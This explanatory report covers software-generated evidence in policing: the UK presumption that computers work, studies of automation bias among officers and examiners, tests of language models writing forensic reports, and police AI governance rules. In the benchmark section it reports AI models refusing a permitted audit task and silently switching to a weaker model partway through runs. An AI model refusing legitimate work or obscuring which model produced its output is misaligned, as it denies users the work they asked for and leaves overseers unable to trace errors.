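In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption replaced section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which Parliament repealed in 1999. Under that section, a party had to prove that a computer was operating properly before using a statement the computer had produced.

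According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts in the UK's Post Office scandal convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, based on evidence from the Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, which showed shortfalls that did not exist. An accused person could defeat the presumption that the software worked properly with evidence of a fault, but the records that might reveal one belonged to the Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself. American defendants face much the same difficulty under Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure.

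Supporters of the presumption that computers work properly argue that it saves time, because phone bills, till receipts and door-entry records appear in many cases, usually undisputed. A defendant with a real reason to doubt a record can raise it, and the prosecution must then prove that the software worked. Critics answer that this protects defendants only if they can find the fault themselves. One compromise would be to keep the presumption for routine records but require disclosure of error reports and test results when the software's output is central to the charge.

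The UK Ministry of Justice asked for views in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). According to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence*, the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including through AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. Such a reform would presumably cover a wallet cluster but not a provider's record of a login, although an internet company's faulty lookup program could be argued either way. The consultation closed in April 2025, and the presumption is still under review as of December 2026.

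### Tools that only produce leads

Both reforms concern evidence presented in court. Police use many of the tools described earlier only to decide where to look, and a court may never examine those tools.

Gonzales's case involved such a tool, Torrential Downpour Receptor. Before the FBI agent downloaded anything, it had searched the network for addresses of users interested in illegal torrents and sent what it found to a police database, where the agent's software picked up Gonzales's address. The government said that it had not used the Receptor's findings to get the search warrant and would not use them at trial. It used the later downloads for both purposes.

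Campbell refused to give the defence access to the database because it contained details of thousands of investigations and the claim that it might have supplied the illegal files itself was speculation. This was a reasonable application of Rule 16, because the prosecution had to prove the downloads, not the lead. The dispute did produce a useful admission from the government that the Receptor can flag a person who has a torrent but none of the illegal files it describes. Nobody had to measure how often that happens, because it did not matter to Gonzales's guilt, but it matters to anyone the police investigate as a result.

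The same would apply in the invented case of the grandfather's photograph. Suppose police searched the home of the man two streets away and found unrelated illegal files. Prosecutors would charge him with possessing those files, and the classifier's score of 0.91 would have no bearing on whether he had them. His lawyer could ask whether the search was lawful, which might involve the rules on unviewed files, but a court could decide that without finding out how often the classifier is wrong. If police found nothing, there would be no trial in which to test the classifier.

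Guilty pleas remove most of the remaining opportunities to test the evidence in court. ProPublica reviewed 17 closed CSAM cases that federal prosecutors in Los Angeles had brought since 2017, and 15 had ended in plea deals. Sometimes the defence does not know that a tool exists. ProPublica cites a 2013 Reuters report that the US Drug Enforcement Administration had trained agents to keep certain sources of leads out of the public record.

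Even a lawyer who learns about the tool may find no records to examine. According to the Child Protection System's user manual, officers could look up marketing data linked to internet and email addresses. The manual warned them to confirm the information by other means and said that the system kept no logs of these searches.

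## Experiments on human reviewers and on the tools they check

A court may never examine a tool that only produced a lead, so the officer or analyst who checks its output can be the last person able to stop a mistake. Case files don't show how often these checks work, because they mostly record the errors that reviewers missed. Researchers can measure this in an experiment by giving people a set of outputs, knowing which are wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones people accept. Most of the experiments closest to police work measure something slightly different, such as whether two examiners find the same evidence or whether officers trust a recommendation.

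### Examiners working alone

The value of a human check depends partly on how well people do the same work without advice from software. Nina Sunde of the Norwegian Police University College and Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London, tested this in a 2021 study, which is also part of Sunde's thesis *Constructing digital evidence*. They gave 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries the same evidence file, which imitated a work computer and contained documents, emails, chats and browsing history. The examiners had four to five hours to analyse it and write a report, according to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*.

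All of them knew that somebody had leaked confidential information. One group also learned that the suspect had confessed, and another learned that the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute, which weakly suggested a motive. A third group received information that suggested innocence, and a control group received no additional information.

The researchers had identified 11 relevant traces in the file, none of them complex. No examiner found all 11. Two thirds found between five and eight, and about a quarter found four or fewer, as Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports. The group that expected innocence found the fewest, and the group told about the wage dispute found significantly more. The confession made little difference compared with the control group, perhaps because an examiner who already has a confession sees less reason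 to keep searching.

Examiners given the same information also disagreed with one another. Sunde and Dror measured agreement with a coefficient on which 0.80 or more counts as strong and below 0.667 as inadequate. The highest score was 0.51, in the group that knew about the confession.

This disagreement makes a human check harder to interpret. A reviewer may be wrong to disagree with a program, or may agree with it after overlooking the same trace. The experiment included no software verdict, but it suggests that a label such as "apparent CSAM" could also affect what an analyst notices. It had only about 13 people in each group, and it counted the traces they noticed but did not test whether they would have accused an innocent person.

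A "black box" study scores examiners on problems with known answers, without assessing how they reached their conclusions. Forensic Resources' *Results from a Black Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners*, an article for defence lawyers, describes one in which accuracy varied widely. The researchers compared the scores with each examiner's education, training, laboratory, court experience and history of proficiency testing. Only completing a certification programme was associated with better scores. Certification may teach useful skills, or better examiners may be more likely to seek it. The results offer little support for police forces choosing reviewers for their years in court or their accredited laboratory.

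### When software recommends and an officer decides

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, tested how serving police officers respond to AI advice. They sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch officers, and 124 completed enough of it to be included. Each officer read up to three short scenarios, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to help seal off the area. A mock AI system predicted the escape routes and recommended one of two locations.

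The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location they would naturally choose. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so officers would expect to wait near the motorway. The system recommended the expected location to some officers and the other location to the rest. Half of the experimental groups also received a one-sentence explanation. The officers then chose a location and rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7.

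| Recommendation | Average trust without explanation | Average trust with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Goes against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted matching advice about 0.4 points more, after the researchers accounted for repeated answers from the same person. The explanations had no statistically significant effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, although that link was only just statistically significant.

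Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly and only trust advice that confirms what they already think. The first claim seems fair, but the second is too strong, because average trust in advice that did not confirm their view was still well above 4, the middle of the scale. The researchers also dropped a group that had received no advice, so the analysis cannot show how often the system changed an officer's choice.

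More importantly for human review, neither location was correct, so an officer who rejected the advice may have been exercising good judgement or ignoring a useful warning. The experiment tests whether officers agree with a machine, not whether they catch its errors. Selten and colleagues point out that officers are unlikely to correct an error that fits their own bias, which is worrying when a program has learned the same bias from past police decisions.

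Officers also have no intuition against which to check many cybercrime outputs. An experienced officer has a view about where robbers drive, but not about which of two strangers held an internet address at 23:40. In the invented case of the grandfather's photograph, the wrong name would not have surprised the analyst.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), an experiment on predictive policing, compared retired police officers with members of the public and gave them explanations as text, pictures or both. The combination raised the officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions. No type of explanation helped people trust the system to the right degree. Together, the two studies give police forces little reason to expect that adding explanations will make officers better reviewers.

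### Green's case against human oversight

Legislators have generally assumed that people can oversee algorithms. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were guidance, and ten concerned two disputed American risk assessment tools. These policies rarely cited evidence that oversight works. Those that cited research on how people use algorithms usually did so to warn that people rely on them too much.

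Green concludes that the vast majority of studies suggest people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. People accept bad recommendations, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often reject good ones.

Overruling a program is not in itself a sign of good oversight. Suppose a program gives the right answer in 95 cases out of 100, and a reviewer who cannot spot its mistakes reverses ten answers at random. On average, nine or ten of those answers were right, so the review lowers the number of correct results from 95 to about 86. A manager who saw only the ten reversals might take them as proof of the reviewer's independence.

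Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm, because it makes a flawed tool look safe and lets agencies and vendors pass the blame to junior staff. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here a rule puts staff in that position in advance. Laboratory results on individual reviewers cannot prove this claim about institutions, but it is more plausible if those reviewers usually fail.

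Later evidence is somewhat more favorable to experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias (accepting machine output too readily) and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, so participants had a reason to hurry and no stake in the result. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts doing their own kind of work. A few others also gave experts familiar tasks and found only weak effects.

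This is a reasonable criticism of studies that ask internet users to predict whether a stranger will reoffend, but it does not show that expertise prevents the bias. As the survey notes, most studies that found the bias also involved predictions, which are harder than judging something already in front of the reviewer, so the type of task may explain part of the difference. Doctors are experts too, and a systematic review of clinical decision support, summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), found that wrong advice made users more likely to make errors.

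The findings on the Dutch officers do not refute Green either, because people who accept only what they already believed will miss a machine's errors, just as people who accept whatever it says will. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias appears mainly where people have used very reliable systems for a long time, and their officers used the mock system three times at most. An analyst whose last five hundred exact hash matches were all correct is at much greater risk of accepting the next one when it is wrong.

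### Checking what a language model wrote

A phone summary is harder to review than a single recommendation because it may contain two hundred separate claims. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked such reports claim by claim in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*. In July 2026 they gave three language models the records from an Android phone and asked for a forensic report. They instructed the models to use only the supplied evidence, cite it, and avoid unsupported interpretation.

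The first case used 2,192 records from a public test dataset. The researchers had identified 27 facts that a complete report should contain, and the reports from all three models included all 27. But each report also contained claims that the records did not support.

| Model | Claims in report | Supported | Unsupported | Contradicted or overstated | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 203 | 156 | 43 | 4 | 168 of 189 |
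| Llama 3.1 8B | 142 | 85 | 56 | 1 | 0 of 135 |
| Qwen3-235B | 202 | 175 | 26 | 1 | 145 of 189 |

A supervisor who checked these reports only for important omissions would have approved all of them. A reviewer who checked Llama's citations would probably have noticed the problem, because the first one they followed would have failed. Gemini's invalid citations would have been easier to miss, since a reviewer who followed ten of its citations at random would have found all ten valid about 30% of the time.

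The second case tested whether the models would make unsupported claims. The evidence was 65 technical records from an old LG phone belonging to one of the researchers. Under the rules of the test, nobody could responsibly report any finding about the user from these records, but the models still made claims. After the researchers set aside 17 statements with no factual substance, 48 remained, of which only eight had support. A real investigator may well face this situation with a seized phone that holds nothing of interest. A model's report stating that nothing was found would be far more useful to the suspect than a page of weak suggestions.

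Das and colleagues put the "hallucination rate" across both cases at 28%, which combines claims that the records contradict with claims that they merely fail to support. Only four of the 595 substantive claims contradicted the evidence. The 163 unsupported claims might include reasonable guesses or even true statements, though a guess written as a finding can still mislead a prosecutor. The experiment also used only one report per model and case. None of the three models was among the strongest of 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of how a better model would perform.

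The study's three reviewers, doctoral researchers with forensic training, labelled every claim, then checked the labels independently. The two rounds of labels matched on 494 of 612 claims (81%), and the researchers had to resolve the other 118. They had written definitions, well-organised evidence and no suspect in custody. If careful reviewers in these conditions disagree on about one claim in five, a single officer's approval of a long summary is weak evidence that the summary is right. Das and colleagues did not measure how long the work took, but at one minute a claim, checking the Gemini report alone would take more than three hours.

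The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected less. The task was far from police work, but many review screens also make it more work to reject a suggestion than to accept it, because accepting takes one click while rejecting opens a form that asks for reasons.

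Security professionals can also fail to recognise false text in their own field. A review of AI in online investigations, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), cites an experiment in which professional threat hunters, who look for signs of intruders in computer networks, judged deliberately misleading content to be genuine. The experiment had only ten participants, too few to establish how often this happens.

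Reviewers sometimes catch a tool's mistake. At a 2026 contest described in Cyber Triage's *DFIR AI 2026 Challenge Winners*, Matti Saarelma used Google's Gemini to analyse a timeline of activity on a computer. Gemini misinterpreted the letters "DC" as a domain controller, a server that manages logins on a company network. Saarelma checked and found they came from the Windows XP recycle bin, which gives deleted files names of this kind. Many officers would not know this and could mistake an ordinary deleted file for a sign of an attack on a server.

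### ChatGPT against a university laboratory

In January 2026, Sudhakaran and Kshetri's *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* compared ChatGPT with a panel of forensic researchers from Sudhakaran's laboratory at the Florida Institute of Technology on five kinds of task: finding malware in copies of a computer's memory, identifying the sender of a phishing email, rebuilding a timeline from incomplete data, judging whether a video was real, and spotting a dishonest insider from access logs.

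ChatGPT reportedly did badly. It flagged harmless system processes as malware, filled gaps in the timeline with invented activity, accepted a deepfake as authentic, and treated ordinary night-time maintenance as suspicious. The human panel marked the gaps as gaps and compared odd logins with work schedules. Having ChatGPT sort the material and people check it supposedly worked best.

The errors are plausible and useful as a list of things to look for, but the comparison is too weak to show whether ChatGPT or the panel is better. The test covered only 20 cases or prompts. The paper gives no false positive or false negative rates for ChatGPT, the panel or the combination, despite its stated aim of quantifying them, and does not identify the version of ChatGPT. The panel members belonged to the laboratory running the test and also judged ChatGPT's answers. They knew which answers came from the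 machine, which could have made them stricter.

Some prompts were also likely to produce errors. One asked ChatGPT to identify an attacker from an email header, which is usually not enough to establish identity. The right response was to refuse, as a good forensic tool should. But an investigator would rarely ask the question in that form, and the panel was free to say that the question had no answer. The paper shows that a careless request can produce a confident accusation, a risk that training officers better might reduce.

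Sudhakaran and Kshetri also describe the combined method's success in general terms. They do not compare people who checked wrong ChatGPT output with people who worked without it, so the checkers might have done just as well, or better, by ignoring ChatGPT. A test would compare three groups on the same cases: the software alone, people alone, and people who see the software's answer.

In a study announced by Magnet Forensics (2026), which sells forensic software, twenty trained examiners and the company's own system each judged the same 14 video files. The files included camera originals, edited clips and AI-generated footage, and researchers compared the judgments with the known truth. With 14 files, one mistake changes a score by about seven percentage points. The company has an obvious interest in how its product performs, though a peer-reviewed journal published the study. The study compared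 examiners with the system, so it cannot show whether an examiner who sees the system's result would notice that it is wrong.

### Benchmarks on forensic tasks

Benchmarks test language models on a fixed set of problems and score the answers automatically or against a marking scheme. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (March 2026) tested models on security incident analysis. On malware tasks of medium difficulty, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 81%, while DeepSeek-Reasoner and o3-mini stayed below 50%. On the hard malware tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored highest, at just above 40%. Copies of computer memory were difficult for all models, and even the largest version of Llama 3.1 scored under 20% on network forensics.

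These scores are out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both released several stronger models, but the ranking of tasks by difficulty may still hold. Reading a plain text log or a phishing email was easy, while tasks that required a model to run specialist programs and combine their results were hard. The easy tasks are also the ones where a human can check the answer quickly.

*How good are slop vestigators* tests newer models by having them audit a message board and report what they find. The task is closer to an internal investigation than to police forensics. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score (51.5%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (48.6%), Claude Opus 4.8 (45.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (45.4%). Seventy percent of the score depends on how many of the known findings the model reports, and the rest on the quality of its short summary. A model with such a score would leave a good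 deal for a human investigator to find.

Anthropic's models sometimes refused the task during the test and passed it to a weaker model, which complicates accountability. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request. Opus 5 switched to Opus 4.8 partway through all three of its two-hour runs and two of its three half-hour runs. If an officer recorded only Opus 5 as the author of one of these reports, the record would be wrong for part of the report, and testing Opus 5 later would not reveal the cause of an error that Opus 4.8 had made.

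The judges at the Cyber Triage contest had a related difficulty with an entry that combined Claude with several established forensic programs. They could not tell which of these tools had produced the useful results. They also noticed that many of the reported signs of intrusion came from the same place in memory, but could not determine whether Claude or one of the other programs was responsible. The judges were experts with access to the whole submission, so an officer who has only the final report has little chance of finding the source of such an oddity.

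Police forces would need to know which cases a model gets wrong even if its benchmark score were very high. If a model is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who has seen 99 correct answers may be poorly prepared to notice the one error. Police forces would also need scores on their own kind of data, because a benchmark built from corporate break-ins is a poor test of how well a model understands slang in a teenager's messages.

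### How far the laboratory resembles casework

Curley and colleagues, in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, accept that irrelevant information can bias forensic examiners but warn that flawed methods and unrealistic tasks limit how far the findings apply to real cases. The experiments on software have similar weaknesses. The Dutch officers said they could relate to the scenarios, giving them 5.2 out of 7 on average, but they were answering an online survey, and their choices did not affect a real case.

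Real stakes could make officers more careful than experimental subjects, because a wrong name may put an innocent person in jail. But pressure to clear a backlog of reports could make them less careful. The International AI Safety Report says that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so casework could either increase or reduce the bias.

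Laboratory tasks also contain far more bad advice than most casework. In the Dutch experiment, more than half of the recommendations went against the officers' expected judgement, whereas an analyst who handles exact hash matches might go months without seeing a wrong one. People searching images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A reviewer who catches eight mistakes out of ten in a one-hour experiment may therefore do worse after a year of checking a tool that is almost always right.

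In most experiments each person also works alone, while in an investigation several people review the case in turn. Later reviewers might catch what the first one missed. But if the detective reads only the analyst's conclusion, and the prosecutor reads only the detective's affidavit, neither of them examines the underlying evidence. An experiment could test this by giving a chain of reviewers the same wrong output and varying how much of the original evidence each one sees.

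### What makes a review catch more errors

Time is the most obvious requirement, and indirect evidence supports it. A 2010 synthesis of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when under heavy mental load. In the annotation experiment, even a little extra effort discouraged corrections. These findings don't show how many minutes an analyst needs for a CyberTip. A minimum time could also fail if the analyst spends it looking at the same misleading label, so how the analyst uses the time probably matters more.

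The evidence is better for giving reviewers independent information. *Trusting the Tool* reports that over-reliance fell in several experiments that asked people to make their own decision before seeing the machine's answer. In practice, an analyst would classify the photograph before seeing the label "apparent CSAM". A second analyst would repeat an address lookup from the provider's original log instead of approving the first analyst's result. This takes longer than reading a finished report because analysts do part of the work twice.

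A reviewer can have too little information as well as too much. Sunde and Dror recommend that examiners see only what is relevant to their task and not be told facts such as a confession or an earlier arrest. But Google's reviewers might have cleared the father in San Francisco if they had seen that a nurse had asked for the photographs. Reviewers need the relevant evidence and should see other people's conclusions later, if at all.

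*Trusting the Tool* also explains why studies of explanations seem to conflict. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. A link from each sentence of a phone summary to the original message meets this condition, because following a link takes seconds and reading every message on the phone takes weeks. Links don't help the reviewer find messages that the summary leaves out. For that, the reviewer would have to read a sample of the phone's messages chosen without using the summary.

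The authority to refuse is the least tested of these conditions. In the Dutch experiment, the officers could ignore the recommendation without asking permission or giving a reason. A real analyst may need a supervisor's permission to reject a match but not to accept one. An experiment could require half of its reviewers to justify only rejections and the other half to justify every decision, then compare how many wrong outputs each group accepts.

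Planting known errors would measure how well reviewers catch them. Sunde and Dror suggest blind testing, in which examiners do not know which cases are fake. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. A CSAM unit could add lawful photographs to its queue with the usual label, and an address unit could add requests with one wrong digit. Regular tests would also mean that reviewers see errors more often, which might keep them more alert. In the black box study, however, examiners who had previously taken proficiency tests did not score better than others, although those were not necessarily blind tests given during ordinary work.

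If an analyst catches 18 out of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anything from about 68% to 99%, so the result could not separate a poor reviewer from an excellent one. Catching 180 out of 200 narrows the range to roughly 85% to 94%. The unit would also need somebody outside the review team to keep a list of the planted cases and remove any that the analyst accepts, because a planted case left in the system could lead to a wrongful arrest.

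## How police forces arrange human review, and what investigators report

A police force has to decide who its reviewers are, what they check and what they record before it can test them with planted errors. Police organisations have published rules on some of these points, mainly in the Australian Federal Police's statement on AI, the British police chiefs' covenant and the national guidance based on it, a toolkit from INTERPOL and the United Nations, and the quality rules for digital forensics in England and Wales.

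### The Australian Federal Police

The Australian Federal Police (AFP) investigates national crime, including hacking and online child abuse. Its technology manager, Benjamin Lamont, says that an investigation typically involves 40 terabytes of data and that the AFP's child exploitation centre receives 58,000 referrals a year, or about 160 a day. GMX's *Australian Federal Police has 'no choice' over embracing AI* reports that Lamont considers the work "beyond human scale".

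The Australian Federal Police (AFP)'s public statement on AI requires human review of machine-produced material before anyone uses it in an operational decision (June version, reproduced in ANU Cybernetics' *Australian Federal Police*, 2026). An individual "appointee", the AFP's word for its officers and staff, remains responsible for the decision. The AFP does not specify the reviewer's rank or training, or require a record of the check.

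The promise covers only material that the AFP uses. Suppose object recognition software searches 200,000 photographs from a seized computer and marks 300 that seem to show a weapon. An investigator who looks at all 300 has fulfilled the promise, even if the software missed an important photograph. With translated text, an officer who doesn't speak the suspect's language can check that the English makes sense, but not that it matches what the suspect wrote.

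The Australian Federal Police (AFP) discloses six AI capabilities. It uses transcription, translation and text recognition in operations, object recognition and 3D mapping to a limited extent, and a language model for limited general purposes. It withholds a detailed list of uses because it believes publicity could ruin sensitive methods. Its internal Responsible Technology Committee weighs the legal, ethical, privacy and operational risks of new systems. External bodies such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the privacy regulator can see classified information, so they could examine how staff review AI outputs, but the AFP does not say that any of them does.

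In September 2026 the AFP launched an AI strategy for 2026–28, covering people, process, technology and partnerships. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026), a page that uses a language model to summarise changes in government statements, reports that the AFP revised its own statement in October to match. The force added promises to use well-tested systems, give staff the skills to use AI responsibly, and build human judgement into its governance. In June the statement already included the rule on reviewing outputs, and the summary mentions no new duty to record the reviews.

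### The British covenant and national guidance

All members of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which brings together the UK's senior police leaders, endorsed the principles in its *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023) on 28 September 2023. Under the covenant, everyone who develops or uses AI in policing must give the principles "due regard". This duty is fairly weak, since a force can consider a principle and still decide not to follow it. According to UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI*, the covenant calls for AI that is lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. Chief constables and elected police and crime commissioners are responsible for upholding it, with help from ethics committees.

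The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, has turned the covenant into more practical guidance. Its *Data ethics principles* (2025) require a human to make the final decision whenever a technology's output might affect a person, group or community. As written, the AFP's rule is stricter because it applies to each piece of machine-produced material before use. The College's rule could allow several automated steps as long as a person takes the last one. In the invented case of the grandfather's photograph, the police would have complied with the College's rule and still arrested the wrong man.

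In *Ongoing monitoring* (2025), the College of Policing tells each force to set its own level of human oversight and quality assurance for every AI tool, so two neighbouring forces could buy the same program and check it quite differently. Chief constables are accountable for the technology they authorise, but officers remain responsible for how they use it and must judge when not to follow its recommendations. If an analyst accepts a wrong match, neither the analyst nor the chief constable can simply blame the other.

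Review also costs money, and the College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* advises forces to include the human in the loop when they estimate a tool's cost. A force under financial pressure might be tempted to ignore this sensible advice. If a new program scores 500 reports a day and a person needs five minutes to check each score, the force would need about 42 hours of staff time a day, which is more than five full-time staff can provide.

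The College of Policing's *Data-driven technologies* sets rules on records that suit short deployments better than continuous ones. The senior officer responsible for a deployment must ensure that commanders and the technology's operators complete logs. The force should publish a register of deployments that affect the public, and one senior person should have the power to stop the technology. This works well for a facial recognition van that goes out for a few hours, but a classifier in a child abuse unit may run all year after a single decision to switch it on, so one entry in the register could cover thousands of reviews. The College does not ask forces to log each time a reviewer overrules the software.

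Forces can keep sensitive details from the public if they share them with oversight bodies. According to the College of Policing's *Introduction* (2025), the guidance applies only to overt uses of technology, because covert work involves other legislation. Cybercrime officers often work covertly, for instance when they watch a criminal forum without its members knowing, so the guidance doesn't cover some of the tools they use.

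It is unclear whether forces follow the guidance. When the College consulted on a draft, the campaign group Privacy International told it that police should already have been assessing their technologies against existing law but did not appear to be doing so. Researchers on PROBabLE Futures, a university project on AI in criminal justice, spent a year compiling a list of the tools because no single source existed. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reports that they found 70 tools in policing and the courts, 27 of them live and around 34 in pilots or trials.

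The government hopes to fix this through PoliceAI, a national centre for England and Wales. Walker-Smith's *PoliceAI* (2026) reported the centre's launch in June. The centre will keep a public registry of the AI that forces use, listing each tool's purpose, its risks and what the force has done about them. In *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a factsheet from the same month, the government says it expects every chief constable to complete the registry and will act if they don't. It was still working out what forces must disclose, and expected to allow the same exemptions as freedom of information law. PoliceAI will test tools but will not decide whether a force should use them or how officers should act on the results. The planned registry entries don't include figures on how reviewers respond to a tool's output.

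### The INTERPOL and UNICRI toolkit

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and UNICRI, a United Nations crime research institute, wrote a voluntary toolkit for police forces worldwide. Neither body checks whether forces follow it. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) recommends that people make the final decision in certain cases and advises against systems that act on the world without supervision. Where approving every step would be too burdensome, it allows a person to be "on the loop", overseeing the system's design and monitoring its work without approving each output.

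The toolkit is more specific about records than the Australian statement or the College's guidance. Forces should document the input data, the model and its settings, the output, the user's name, the date and any other relevant information. With this record, an auditor could run the same file through the same version of a classifier and check whether the score is the same. But the list does not expressly include the reviewer's decision. If one analyst runs the program and another checks the result, a force could record everything on the list without recording that the second analyst disagreed.

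INTERPOL and UNICRI also want forces to tell the public, and especially the people affected, when they use or have used a system. They say suspects and victims should be able to get information about the AI used in their case. UNICRI's *Transparency in action* (May 2026) added that agencies should state clearly which systems they use and why. The AFP's refusal to list its uses fits poorly with this advice, though the AFP could argue that the six capabilities it has disclosed partly meet it. Auditors can come from inside or outside the force. An internal auditor may get access more easily but find it harder to criticise a colleague.

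### Quality rules for digital forensics

The strictest rules apply to laboratory work. The Forensic Science Regulator, a public official for England and Wales, gained statutory powers under a 2021 Act, and its code of practice took effect in October 2023. The code covers police units and private companies that extract and analyse data from seized phones and computers. They generally need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, and must declare in their reports whether they comply with the code.

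Under the standard, a laboratory must show that a method works before relying on it. Its records must identify who carried out each activity and who checked the results, with the dates. If somebody amends a record, the laboratory must keep the original and note who changed what. So if a program attributes a message to the wrong user and an examiner corrects the entry, the laboratory should keep both versions. This requirement comes closer than the other arrangements described here to a record of people overruling software. But a laboratory might not apply it to everything. An examiner who deletes a bad paragraph from a language model's draft may regard that as ordinary editing and keep no copy.

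The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses laboratories and publishes the list of activities for which it has accredited each one, but not its full findings. The Regulator can investigate a unit and order it to stop work that puts justice at risk, and courts can take a breach of the code into account. The other three sets of rules do not carry such consequences by themselves. But an analyst who ranks CyberTips or looks up an internet address is not examining a seized device, so the code probably doesn't cover the steps at which the invented case went wrong.

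| Arrangement | Who reviews, and when | What staff must record | Who can audit | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP statement | A person, before operational use | No record of the review specified | Ombudsman and other federal bodies | Detailed uses and methods |
| UK covenant and College guidance | A person, at the final decision; each force sets the detail | Deployments and technologies | Ethics committees and regulators | Sensitive details; covert uses are outside the guidance |
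| INTERPOL and UNICRI toolkit | A person, for certain decisions | Input, model, settings, output, user and date | Internal or external auditors | Depends on national law |
| Forensic Science Regulator's code | Laboratory staff, before they report results | Who did and checked the work, and any amendments | UKAS and the Regulator | Full assessment findings and case records |

### What investigators told researchers

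For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 criminal investigators from one British law enforcement agency, and one more investigator sent written answers. A senior manager chose three teams and invited their members to take part. The interviews lasted up to 90 minutes.

The agency did not allow recordings, so one interviewer asked the questions while another took notes, and the remarks in the study come from those notes. Two researchers then listed what each interviewee wanted from the software. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was between 0.42 and 0.52 for the first three interviews and between 0.62 and 0.86 for the rest. They identified 827 separate requirements.

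The investigators were discussing a system that the researchers were still developing with the agency. It would analyse potentially distressing criminal material and flag signs of crime, but the agency kept the type of crime, the data and the models confidential. The study therefore provides evidence of what investigators expected from such a tool, but not of how they would behave when using it. The investigators did have experience of older software. One recalled a tool that identified some things correctly but produced many false positives, and said they had not seen any automated tool work as well as a person.

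To trust the software, the investigators wanted a summary report explaining each result. One thought a confidence score would help and preferred a tool that indicated when a result was uncertain. Some expected to trust the software only after using it for a while, but long experience with a reliable tool also seems to make people stop checking it. Experiments have not shown that explanations reliably improve officers' decisions, so the explanations the investigators asked for may make them more comfortable with the software without improving their accuracy.

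Investigators often complained about their workload, and one called the volume of cases "enormous". They wanted software to reduce manual work and spare them some of the distressing material, though at least one would accept a slower tool if it was more accurate. When the researchers asked which quality mattered most, those in two interviews said ease of use. A reviewer with a long queue may have good reason to want this, but a tool that is easy to use can also make it easy to accept a wrong result.

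Nowack and colleagues trained several models to look for the same kind of criminal activity so that the system would not miss it. This design could add to investigators' work, which it is meant to reduce. Suppose three models each wrongly flag one lawful item in a thousand, and never the same item. If the system flags whatever any of them flags, investigators will have three times as many false alarms to check as with one model.

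Several investigators said a person had to check the results, and one could not imagine passing them on without being certain. Another wanted to keep the option of deciding manually. Checks on the whole system could be much less frequent, perhaps monthly or yearly. The researchers assigned these checks to data scientists and approval of the data to data protection officers, and made investigators the "ultimate decision makers".

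This division of tasks leaves unclear who would have to explain a mistake to a court or to the person harmed. The obvious person would be the investigator who confirmed the wrong flag, even if a data scientist had not tested the model for eleven months. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone describes this risk, and investigators' wish to have the final say might make it worse.

Two of them said they would gladly spend time giving the system feedback, and one offered to explain why they had changed an output. Such explanations would show where the software fails and help to retrain it. But the offer would be harder to keep during a busy working day. With 50 corrections, two minutes for each explanation would take an hour and forty minutes.

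Nowack and colleagues conclude that police software is very unlikely ever to become fully automatic. They base this on interviews with investigators who believe it, which is weaker evidence than a test of what the software can do. The dozen interviewees came from one agency and were chosen through a manager, so they cannot represent the police in general. Of two other studies the researchers cite, one found that police officers had mixed views of AI and the other found positive views.

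### What reviewers say they check and what logs would show

Interviews and surveys about how people check automated results can only collect what they remember or are willing to admit. The answers can be inaccurate even if most people aren't lying. An examiner who spent an hour on one doubtful result will remember it better than the 200 that took a few seconds each. People may also describe the procedure they were taught instead of what they did, especially if they think their employer will see the answers.

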